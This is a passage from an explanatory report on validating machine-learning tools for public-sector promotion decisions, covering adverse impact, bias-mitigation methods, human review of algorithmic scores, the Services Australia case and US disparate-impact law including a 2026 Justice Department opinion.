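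In this example, a common line fitted to everyone would predict too little for group B, so the agency would turn away group B candidates who would have done well. Research on hiring tests more often finds the reverse. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that intercept differences are more common than slope differences, and that a common line typically predicts too much for racial minority candidates.

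The agency can't settle this with one round. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, then with 60 team leaders from group A and 14 from group B, the standard error of b₂ is about 0.24, which is larger than the 0.2 difference the agency is trying to detect. The agency would need about eleven rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size, and more to detect a difference in slope.

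The test also relies on the managers' ratings being accurate. If managers rate group B 0.2 too low regardless of work quality, a tool that favors neither group will seem to overpredict for group B by 0.2, and a tool biased against group B by that amount will pass. The agency should therefore repeat the test with the reviewers' error rates and the simulated week. If a difference appears only in the managers' ratings, the agency should examine how the managers rate people before changing the model.

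### Adding and reweighting evidence

The agency can often narrow the gap by also measuring something else the job requires. The tool's scores are 0.24 standard deviations lower on average in group B. Suppose the caseload exercise has a correlation of 0.33 with performance, the same average in both groups, and a correlation of 0.20 with the tool. Here are the results of combining the two in different proportions if the agency still selects the top 74.

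| Weighting | Correlation with performance | Gap between groups (standard deviations) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Tool and exercise equally | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Tool at half the exercise's weight | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Exercise alone | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

Adding the exercise improves both columns at first. After that, halving the tool's weight narrows the gap further but lowers the correlation by about 0.02, so the agency has to choose between a smaller gap and a higher correlation. Psychologists call a set of weights Pareto-optimal if no other set gives a smaller gap without a lower correlation. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which choosing weights this way increased the share of minority hires by as much as 100% without lowering expected performance.

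The method works only if the new measure also has a small gap. If group B also scored 0.24 lower on the exercise, the equal mixture would have a gap of 0.31, larger than the gap on either measure alone, because the group gaps add up in full while individuals' high and low scores on the two measures partly cancel. The exercise also needs assessors for 400 people. If the agency gives it only to the tool's top 74, the tool will already have screened out most of group B.

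Weights that look best in one group of candidates can perform worse in the next. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 328 articles on reducing bias in algorithms, puts the minimum sample for comparing two groups at about 300 people. The agency would reach that number after about four rounds.

### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can use oversampling to try to keep a model from reproducing an imbalance in past decisions. They copy the files of successful people from the less favored group until both groups have the same success rate in the training data.

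*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States. The employer had passed 60 percent of white, 46 percent of Black and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants. The researchers trained 9,702 models to predict those decisions from interview transcripts, questionnaires about traits such as work ethic, or both.

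In the most accurate type of model, equalizing the pass rates in the training data raised the impact ratio from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, and it lowered accuracy from 70.6 to 69.3 percent. Making Black and Hispanic applicants 1.4 times as likely as white applicants to succeed in the training data raised the ratio for nonwhite applicants as a whole by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Artificial applicants, which software made by blending real ones, worked about as well as copies of actual applicants. The effect is probably small because copying changes how often a group succeeds in the training data but not the answers its members give. The model can raise their scores only through answers that they give more often than others do.

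Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's earlier decisions, so the study can't show whether job performance would have suffered. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) makes this point about its own recruitment models, explaining that if the old labels are biased, a model that ignores gender should agree with them a little less. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that the benefit of giving some training examples more weight than others also depends on the definition of fairness.

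*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) studies a different change, making a shortlisting algorithm's choices less similar to those of the managers who see the shortlist. Managers judge only the people on the shortlist, so the method gives extra weight to those who had been unlikely to make it. An agency could weight its performance ratings the same way, provided chance plays some part in whom it promotes. If it never promotes people of a certain kind, it has nobody of that kind to give extra weight to.

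### Penalties during training

Developers can also build the gap into what the model tries to minimize:

total cost = prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × gap between groups

The α term keeps the weights small, as in ridge regression. The β term sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary model. Training requires data on people's group membership, but the finished model scores everyone by the same formula without it.

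The most favorable results come from researchers who all worked for HireVue, which sells video interviewing software and has an interest in the findings. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) reports on 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organization. The organization hired 13,518 of them and later rated their teaching. The model predicted those ratings from transcripts of four recorded answers, using 16,285 features of the wording. The researchers compared the penalty with a more common technique, which removes the features that contribute most to the gap.

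| Model | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap in scores | Overprediction for Black teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.134 |
| Light penalty (β = 0.3) | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.238 |
| Medium penalty (β = 1) | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.325 |
| Heavy penalty (β = 100) | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.419 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.509 | 0.343 | 0.287 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.419 |

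The last two columns are in standard deviations. The light penalty cut the gap by a third, and the drop in the correlation was small enough to be due to chance. The heavy penalty nearly eliminated the gap and still did better than removing features. The medium penalty left a gap of 0.24, the same as the agency's, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.70 when an employer selects the top fifth. An employer that wanted to pass the four-fifths rule at that cut-off would need a heavier penalty and would lose more validity.

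These are hiring results, and the performance measure was a single question about teaching quality. The researchers also used software to infer applicants' race from their names and video images, with a reported accuracy of 87 percent. An agency that promotes 74 people a round would need more than 180 rounds to collect as many ratings as the researchers had.

The overprediction column follows from simple arithmetic. Hickman and colleagues' review gives an approximate formula, in standard deviations:

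differential prediction ≈ gap in performance − correlation × gap in scores

Black teachers' ratings were 0.444 lower than white teachers' on average. With the heavy penalty, the formula gives 0.444 − 0.482 × 0.046, or 0.42, almost exactly what the researchers found. When the two groups' scores hardly differ, nearly all of the difference in their ratings becomes prediction error.

### Why the penalty creates differential prediction

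Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a developer forces a model to meet an impact ratio it would not otherwise meet. They showed that the best possible ranking under such a requirement is

adjusted score = expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

The model isn't given anyone's group, so it uses the rest of the file to estimate the probability that each person belongs to the minority group. The weight on that probability, λ, grows as the required ratio gets stricter. Members of the minority group get a larger bonus on average, so the same adjusted score corresponds to different expected performance in the two groups. The only exceptions are when the ordinary model already meets the requirement, which makes λ zero, or when the file contains no clue to anyone's group.

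For example, 70 of the 100 candidates in the Harbor office belong to group B, compared with 30 of the 300 in the other offices. If λ is 0.5 rating points and office is the only clue to group membership, each Harbor candidate gets a bonus of 0.35 points and each candidate elsewhere gets 0.05. The average bonus is 0.26 in group B and 0.08 in group A. If the original predictions were accurate for both groups, the adjusted ones overrate group B by 0.18 points relative to group A.

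The bonus also goes to some group A candidates, who can then pass group B candidates with higher predicted ratings. A group B caseworker outside Harbor with a predicted rating of 3.70 rises to 3.75, while a group A colleague in Harbor rises from 3.50 to 3.85. Zhang and colleagues found many such cases in simulated hiring data. When they required an impact ratio of at least 0.7, over a fifth of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have chosen were no longer selected. Raising the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 also cut the correlation with performance from 0.48 to 0.37.

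Their simulated candidates had only five test scores each, while the teachers' transcripts offered thousands of features. That may explain why validity fell further in the simulation, since a model with more features can more easily replace a phrase that differs between groups with one that doesn't. Hickman and colleagues concluded from their review that methods that optimize for several goals at once can maintain validity while minimizing adverse impact. Rottman and colleagues' results support that for light penalties, but closing the gap almost completely still lowered validity by 0.074.

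Whether the resulting differential prediction is a fault depends on the ratings. Rottman and colleagues argue that if raters are biased against a group, the mismatch between scores and ratings is desirable because the scores no longer reproduce that bias. If the difference in ratings reflects real performance, the penalized model is less accurate for the group it was meant to help. The regression alone can't show which is the case, so an agency that adds a penalty without checking its ratings doesn't know whether it has reduced bias or accuracy.

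### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The most direct method adjusts the model's output without changing the model. The agency could add points to group B's scores, give group B a lower cut-off, rank each candidate only against their own group, or reverse the decisions closest to the cut-off. All of these require the agency to know each candidate's group when it uses the tool. Hickman and colleagues judged such methods unlikely to be useful or legal for selecting employees, and cited earlier reviews suggesting that they harm validity more than changes made before or during training.

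Courts sometimes accepted adjusted scores before Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court approved a settlement under which New York's prison service decided the order of promotions partly by exam scores adjusted for race. The U.S. Code (2011) prohibits adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban explicitly covers promotion, and an agency can't safely assume that a score computed from a personnel file falls outside it.

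Hickman and colleagues think the law probably also rules out a separate model for each group. When the slopes differ, as in the agency's worked example, two lines would predict performance better than one. If so, the agency can use the regression to learn that its score predicts performance less well for group B, but it can't use the group B line to score the caseworker. It has to find inputs that predict performance equally well for every group.

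### Ricci v. DeStefano

The timing of a change also matters. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The written part counted for 60 percent and the oral part for 40 percent, according to *Finds Race-Based Rejection Of Test Results Was Unlawful*, a summary by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Many candidates had studied for months at their own expense. White candidates did better than minority candidates, and the city threw out the results after a public dispute. Firefighters who had done well sued.

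The firefighters who sued New Haven won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Justice Kennedy's majority opinion treated the city's decision as intentional discrimination because the city had rejected the promotion exam results on account of race. An employer could reject results for that reason to avoid liability for adverse impact only if it had a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and New Haven's fear of a lawsuit did not meet that standard.

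An agency that scores its 400 candidates, sees an impact ratio of 0.70 and reruns the tool with a heavier penalty would be in much the same position as New Haven, because it would be changing candidates' existing results on the basis of group. Hickman and colleagues advise making any such change before the tool affects real decisions. They think US law allows developers to use group data at that stage, but acknowledge in their review that no court has ruled on this for machine learning. A 1999 federal appeals court ruling gives them some support. It upheld the dismissal of a suit by white and Latino police officers against Nassau County, New York, which had redesigned its entrance exam to reduce adverse impact. But that ruling came before *Ricci*, and their review came before the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on adverse impact.

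The agency can reduce the risk by experimenting only on archived files, recording why it chose the final version, and freezing that version before a promotion round opens.

### Should a model aim for group outcomes?

RAND's researchers argued in 2023 that the Defense Department should consider using machine learning to assist personnel decisions, partly because people can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a goal. They did not think leaving the decisions entirely to humans was better. The researchers in the teacher study, for instance, could run the same applicants through eight settings of the penalty and report the tradeoff at each one, which nobody can do with a promotion board. RAND built software for such comparisons and demonstrated it on a hypothetical promotion algorithm.

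RAND also warned that an algorithm generally can't satisfy several definitions of equity at once. It found three principles in the department's policies: careers free of discrimination, advancement on merit, and a force that resembles the country. A penalty may help the force resemble the country while weakening advancement on merit. RAND therefore recommended that the department state its goals precisely enough for someone to check them.

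The opposing view is that building group outcomes into a model is itself discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the ruling that led to the law on adverse impact, the Supreme Court said Congress had banned "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority." Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the best penalized model ranks candidates just as a board member would who added points for those who seemed likely to belong to group B. That board member would be discriminating, even if the candidates' files never mentioned group. A group A candidate who loses a place this way has a real complaint, and so does a group B candidate whom the model mistook for a member of group A.

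Defenders of adjusting models to reduce group differences reply that the finished model gives identical files the same score, and that test designers have long checked group results when choosing questions and weights. A model that learned from biased ratings also isn't neutral if left alone. This reply is convincing when an agency is choosing between two tools that predict equally well. It is much less convincing for training a model with a heavy penalty on group differences, which lowers the scores of people with stronger evidence of merit.

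The objection doesn't apply to much of RAND's argument, because auditing a model doesn't change anybody's score. An agency that rejects every penalty can still measure the gap, test for differential prediction and look for better evidence about its candidates. The case for a penalty is strongest when the ratings are biased, but an agency that can show this can fix the problem more directly by collecting better ratings and retraining the model on them, without setting a target for group outcomes.

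## How human review and later changes affect the evidence

Even after an agency has tested a model, adjusted it on archived files and frozen it, the model only produces scores. Who gets promoted also depends on where the agency sets the cut-off, which files the board members read and how often they overrule the score. The agency therefore has to validate the whole decision, which few studies do. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, tested pymetrics' tool but not the decisions made with it. An agency holds all the records, so it can test both the tool and the final choice.

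### What a board can't correct

Having a human make the final decision helps only if that person sees the people the tool got wrong. Officials often point to this human decision when answering doubts about a tool.

Suppose that 80 of the invented agency's 400 candidates would make strong team leaders, and that it has 40 posts. The tool's scores have a corrected correlation of 0.36 with performance. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the tool's top 74 names include about 27 of the 80. The other 53 are false negatives, strong candidates the tool leaves out. A board that reads only those 74 files and never makes a mistake can fill 27 posts with strong leaders but has to give the other 13 to weaker candidates. If the tool sent its top 200 names instead, about 56 of the strong candidates would be among them, and the same board could fill all 40 posts with strong leaders.

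Real boards also make mistakes, and the same limit applies to them. A board can reject a weak caseworker whose supervisor writes well, because it sees her file, but it can't choose a strong one whose file it never sees because her supervisor writes badly.

### When people overrule the tool

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25 percent longer.

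The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided this count by the maximum number of exceptions possible in that pool, because a manager whose applicants are almost all green has few chances to make one. The average rate was 22 percent. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who made the most exceptions should have made the best hires.

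Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers would look like one who had ignored the test. The main outcome was length of stay, which has the same weakness as the Navy's retention figures. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no clear link with exceptions in either direction. They also warn that a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in complex jobs than in the jobs studied.

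Supervisors are likely to have such knowledge in promotion decisions because they have watched the candidates work. In field experiments on promotion to manager at a garment manufacturer in Tanzania, Ho and Huang (2025) found that giving supervisors discretion brought out private information about which workers would manage well, though discretion also had drawbacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice to judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in the extra information they had. An average override effect can therefore hide the difference between reviewers who help and reviewers who do harm, so an agency should measure the effects of both groups.

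Managers can also override low ratings more often than high ones. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm. About 60 percent used the algorithm's rating when it was high, and about 42 percent when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee. Letting managers adjust the final score did not increase use of the low rating, but letting them change the weights in the calculation raised it to 63 percent.

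Letting each board member change the weights would be awkward for a promotion tool, because each would then be using a different version, and the agency has validated none of them. Managers' willingness to use a rating also isn't evidence that the rating is right.

### When people follow the tool

Reviewers may also stop checking the AI's recommendations. In another hiring experiment, Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that needed mathematical ability. The résumés came from people who had taken an international skills test, so the correct judgments were known. Some recruiters got recommendations that were about 85 percent accurate, others got ones that were about 75 percent accurate, and all of them knew which. Those with the better AI judged the candidates less accurately, spent less time and effort on each résumé,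 and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The difference came mostly from experienced recruiters.

The recruiters were freelancers doing an hour's work on a single skill, and a board of senior officials may take more care. This result doesn't justify buying a worse tool, but an agency that replaces its tool with a more accurate one can't assume its decisions will improve by the same amount, or at all.

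In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice bias in a recommendation. They asked 528 online participants to pick three of five job applicants within four minutes. Two qualified applicants were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without recommendations, participants favored white applicants for high-status jobs 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only those from the other group. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted toward them.

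The four qualified applicants were about equally good by design, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker applicant, and doing so was a convenient way to break a tie. Most participants were probably not professional recruiters. But promotion boards also face near ties around the cut-off, where small differences in score decide who is promoted.

### Gender ratios with and without recruiters

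*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of real recruiting, is more favorable to human review. It analyzed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could check the list and then search the database, or skip the list and only search. Recruiters could not see names, photos or gender at any point.

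The researchers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, the same calculation as an impact ratio. For the AI alone, they made this calculation from its top recommendations, taking as many candidates as the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
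| Recruiters who checked the AI's list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts taken from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the AI's list contacted a more balanced group than the AI recommended or than other recruiters contacted without the list. When they chose from the list, the ratio between groups was lower than when recruiters worked without it. Most of the improvement came from the searching they did afterwards, which a promotion board does not do if it only removes names from a list.

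The recruiters decided when to check the list, partly by how hard a vacancy looked and which industry it was in, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed. The AI's own ratio hints at this, at 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies. The ratios also compare contacts with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study can't show that the more balanced lists contained better workers.

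### What to record

Final decisions alone don't show whether a reviewer agreed with the score or gave in to it. McLaughlin (2024), who tested the idea in a simulated hiring task, separates a person's compliance with an algorithm from the decision they would have made without one. An agency can see this difference only if it asks for the reviewer's judgment first. For each file, it should record:

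- the model version, the score and the cut-off that applied
- the reviewer's own rating, entered before the score appears
- how long the reviewer had the file open
- the final vote, and a short reason if it goes against the score
- the candidate's later performance, if the agency promoted them.

Suppose the board promotes 74 people this way. The board and the tool agreed on 44 of them from the start. Reviewers had planned to reject another 20 but changed their minds after seeing a high score, and they promoted the last ten despite a low score. Comparing the later ratings of the 20 and the ten tests the tool's scores against the reviewers' judgment in cases where the two conflicted. One round of promotions isn't enough, because the margin of error would be about three-quarters of a standard deviation either way. Five rounds would reduce it to about a third of a standard deviation.

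The comparison leaves out people the board rejected because of a low score. The agency can use Hoffman and colleagues' method and follow the ones it promotes in a later round, though they will have another year's experience by then.

A low override rate, like the Army leaders' dozen or so substitutions, could mean that the tool is excellent or that the board is accepting its scores without checking them. To find out, the agency can give the board 40 archived files in a practice session, with deliberately wrong scores on ten, and count how many of the ten the members catch.

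Independent ratings of every file use up the time the tool was supposed to save. After a trial period, a random sample of perhaps 100 files a round would be enough to continue the analysis.

### When a validation study goes out of date

A validation study covers one version of a tool, used with one kind of file and one set of candidates and reviewers. Any of these can change even if the tool's name stays the same.

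| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | The weights are different | Score the archived files of past team leaders with both versions and compare the correlations |
| A vendor replaces the language model underneath | The same paragraph produces different numbers | Require notice in the contract, and run the same comparison before using it |
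| The agency changes its evaluation form or rating rules | The files differ, and so may the ratings used as the criterion | Run the tool unseen for the first round under the new rules |
| Supervisors write for the algorithm | Favored phrases spread to everyone's evaluations | Watch for average scores that rise while reviewers' error rates stay the same |
| Eligibility rules change | The tool is scoring different people | Recalculate the correlation and the impact ratio for the new pool |
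| A succession list decides who gets training | The training may cause the success | Give some of the places by lot |
| Reviewers get used to the tool | They may trust it more, or use it better | Repeat the analysis of overrides |

Even if a retrained model's scores correlate 0.95 with the old ones, about 13 of the top 74 names will change. Testing the retrained model on archived records is quick because the performance ratings already exist, but the test is valid only if the developers kept those people out of the new training data.

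A new evaluation form can make promotion decisions worse even when the agency meant it to improve them. *Promotion decisions and the adoption of explicit potential assessment* (2025) found that promoted employees performed worse, on average, after an employer introduced a separate assessment of potential. The paper's explanation is that potential is hard to judge and supervisors did not differentiate enough between people. After such a change, a model trained on the old evaluations would receive new, less informative ratings. A forced distribution of ratings would change, in the same year, both the files the model uses and the criterion its recommendations are tested against.

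Job applicants already commonly write for the algorithm. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that run a CV through screening software before the applicant sends it. Supervisors have the same incentive, and a list of phrases that score well would spread quickly through a unit.

A succession list can correlate with later performance because the people on it get extra training, even if the list has no predictive value. Suppose the agency chose its list at random and sent everyone on it to a command course that improves later performance by 0.4 standard deviations. If half the people who eventually reached the senior post came from the list, being on it would correlate about 0.20 with performance, about the same as the agency's tool before any corrections.

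Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Jobindex never retrained its model, but the ratio for the AI's top recommendations still rose by about 0.002 a month. Kaya and Bogers think a change in the database caused this. The firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study gained more from the test the longer they had it, perhaps because managers learned how to use it. Re-tests should therefore follow a fixed schedule, with earlier ones when results or the system change noticeably. The invented agency might repeat the full study every three rounds, and sooner if a new version replaces more than five of the 74 names, if the override rate doubles, or if the impact ratio falls well below its earlier range. Setting these thresholds before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result matters more than their exact values.

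### Trial running

A sealed study, in which the tool runs alongside the existing process with its scores hidden, also works as a trial run. If the tool's scores correlate 0.80 with the board's ranking, about 27 of the 74 people the board promotes will be outside the tool's top 74. A year later, the agency will know how those 27 performed. Once the tool starts screening out candidates, the agency will no longer get that information, because people like them won't reach the board.

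If the 27 do as well as the other 47, the cut-off would have excluded good leaders. The margin of error after one round is about half a standard deviation, so the trial should last at least two or three rounds.

The next step would be to show scores to a random selection of boards but not to the others, and compare the people the two groups promote. This tests the whole decision directly. A good tool might raise the average performance of new team leaders by about 0.08 standard deviations over the board alone, and detecting that would take roughly 2,450 promotions in each group. The agency would need 66 years to make enough promotions, but an armed service that promotes 7,400 people a round could do so in one round.

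Schulker and colleagues advise the Air Force to treat the stakes of a decision and the tool's influence on it separately, and to raise one or the other gradually. Promotion decisions have high stakes from the start, so the agency would begin with a trial in which the board doesn't see the scores and the tool has no influence. It could then reveal the scores after the board has voted, so that members can reopen files where the score and the vote differ. Letting the score decide which files the board reads would come last, if at all.

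The other route starts by letting the tool make most of a minor decision, such as who gets invited to a one-day workshop, where mistakes do little harm. But supervisors have little reason to tailor their evaluations to an algorithm that only assigns workshop places, so good results might not hold for promotions. Schulker and colleagues also favor early use of software that summarizes evaluations. To see whether the summaries affect votes, the agency should have some members read full files and others read summaries, then compare their ratings.

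### Promotions at Services Australia

Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare and health payments, used AI in selection without a trial. In December 2020 it advertised roles at two middle grades of the Australian Public Service, APS 5 and APS 6, and received about 18,000 applications. According to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022), the agency outsourced the selection to save staff time and used AI-assisted and automated techniques, with no selection panel. Candidates had to reach a pass mark at each of a series of online steps, which included psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers. Their rating on the last step decided whether they entered a pool from which the agency would promote.

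From August 2021 the agency promoted 747 public servants from the pools. The Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions, received 279 applications for review. There were fewer complaints than applications, because most such applications that year came from people who had been promoted themselves and applied in case somebody challenged their promotion. Sixteen committees of three independent members reviewed 115 of the promotions and overturned 11. A committee could overturn a promotion only if it found that another applicant had more merit.

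Committees overturned 11 of the 115 decisions, or nearly 10 percent. Across all agencies, they overturned 12 of 269 that year, so the rate for other recruitment was only about one in 154. The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process* gives almost the same figure, 0.66 percent, for the previous year's overall rate. The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, though the 115 were not a random sample of the 747, and the overall rate has since varied. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS* gives it as 3 percent for 2024–25.

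The Commissioner's account supports only the conclusion that the process did not always pick the best candidates. Press reports presented this as a failure of AI, but the account doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the pass marks, the missing panel or the decision to let the last step settle the result. The committees judged merit from applications, referee reports and sometimes interviews, and nobody compared the later performance of the people they chose with that of the people who were replaced.

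The Commissioner suggested that agencies using such techniques for the first time run a parallel process to check them. The records should also show how an agency assessed merit and compared the candidates, which a list of pass marks can't do. From such a list, a rejected caseworker can learn that she failed the video step, but not what the step measured or why it matters for the job, so she has nothing specific to dispute. In guidance issued in November 2022, the Commissioner asked for a "clear demonstrated connection" between the qualities assessed and the duties of the job (Macdonald, 2022, *Merit protection commissioner releases new guidance on AI recruitment*). The guidance also listed as a myth the idea that agencies are not accountable for what an AI tool decides (Riotact, 2022).

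Australia has since changed its appeals. For jobs advertised from April 1, 2025, the reviewer checks whether the selection process was based on merit instead of comparing the candidates, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Regulation of merit in APS recruitment*. The Commissioner can also audit a process without waiting for a complaint. Reviewing the process suits automated selection in one respect, because a badly chosen pass mark affects thousands of people, not just the person who appeals. But applicants now have to give reasons for thinking the process was not based on merit, which is hard when they have seen only a result. The old committees made the 11 reversals that exposed the problem by judging the same people again from scratch. An agency that wants that check now has to provide its own, for instance by having a panel reassess a random sample of the candidates its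 tool rejected.

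## What the law requires of public employers

Whether an agency can legally promote people with an untested tool depends on the country and on whether its staff are soldiers or civilians. In the United States, the binding rules come from statutes and the courts that interpret them. Agencies such as the EEOC publish guidance on how they read those rules, and professional bodies publish standards for good validation. The Trump administration rewrote much of the guidance in 2026, but only Congress can change the statutes, and the government does not control the professional standards.

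### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Congress wrote the current version of the disparate-impact claim into Title VII in 1991. Suppose the caseworker belongs to group B, the tool leaves her off the list, and she sues.

She must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Here the practice is the cut-off at 74 names. One round would probably not be enough, because a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but three similar rounds would give a statistically significant difference. If she can show that the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the whole process.

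The agency then has to prove that the tool is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. It can use a validation study as evidence. The words "for the position in question" matter because evidence that high scorers are good caseworkers doesn't show that they make good team leaders.

If the agency proves its case, she can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt another practice that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. She might point to the caseload exercise. In the invented figures, combining it with the tool improved the predictions and narrowed the gap.

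An employee who brings a disparate-impact claim does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If she wins, a court can order a promotion, back pay or a change of practice, but the law allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

### Griggs, Albemarle and Watson

The Supreme Court had created this kind of claim 20 years earlier, in *Griggs*. Some of Duke Power's employees had joined its better-paid departments before the company required a diploma or a test, and they continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions. Their record was a rough comparison of the requirement with job performance, and it showed that people could do the work without meeting the requirement.

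Duke Power also argued that it wanted people who could move up later. The Court found that the company had not shown a genuine need to look that far ahead, and left open whether an employer that did show one could select for a future job. A succession list also selects people for future jobs, so an agency defending one would need evidence about the senior post and a reason for choosing people years in advance.

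*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) bears most directly on how to run a validation study. A paper mill in North Carolina used general ability tests to control entry to its skilled jobs. Four months before trial, the mill hired an industrial psychologist, who designed a study comparing current workers' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. Plant officials carried out the study without his oversight. The supervisors compared their workers two at a time and picked the one who did the better job.

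The Court rejected the study for four reasons. Nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors used to choose the better worker, or whether any two of them used the same ones. The scores predicted the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The study concentrated on jobs near the top of each line of progression, although the company used the tests on people entering at the bottom. It also covered only experienced white workers, while the people taking the tests were mostly younger and less experienced, and many were not white.

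Half a century later, a developer could repeat all four mistakes by correlating a model's scores with one overall rating per employee, pooling every specialty, and testing only people who already hold the job. The Army's cadet research had a milder form of the second problem, since its predictions worked far better in some branches than in others. The Court also held that good faith doesn't by itself excuse an employer from back pay, so an agency can't avoid it just by showing that it believed its vendor.

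Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions in the early 1980s and lost each one to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on supervisors' judgment. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees can bring disparate-impact claims against subjective decisions like these, partly because an employer could otherwise avoid such claims by adding an interview to any test. A promotion board's decisions can therefore be challenged whether or not it uses an algorithm, and having a human approve the algorithm's list doesn't prevent a challenge.

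In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor also wrote, for four justices, that employers need not always produce a formal validation study, even for a standardized test, and that courts should consider the cost of a proposed alternative when comparing it with the existing practice. Those points were not binding because only four of the eight participating justices supported them, but the Justice Department relied on the opinion in 2026.

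### The Justice Department's opinion of June 9, 2026

The administration had opposed disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when an executive order set out "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. On June 9, the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

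The lawyers argued that because almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, a law that penalizes unequal effects gives every employer a reason to consider race and adjust its decisions, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam results. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and they reasoned that it must also forbid the government to push employers into doing so. They concluded that disparate impact liability is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

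The pressure they describe is real. The invented agency, with a ratio of 0.70, could pass the four-fifths rule in minutes by replacing two names, while a validation study large enough to defend the list would take nearly three rounds of promotions. But swapping names by group is illegal, which gives the agency a strong reason not to do it. An agency with good evidence that its tool works has no need to change the list. Their argument is strongest for small employers, which may never promote enough people to get that evidence on their own.

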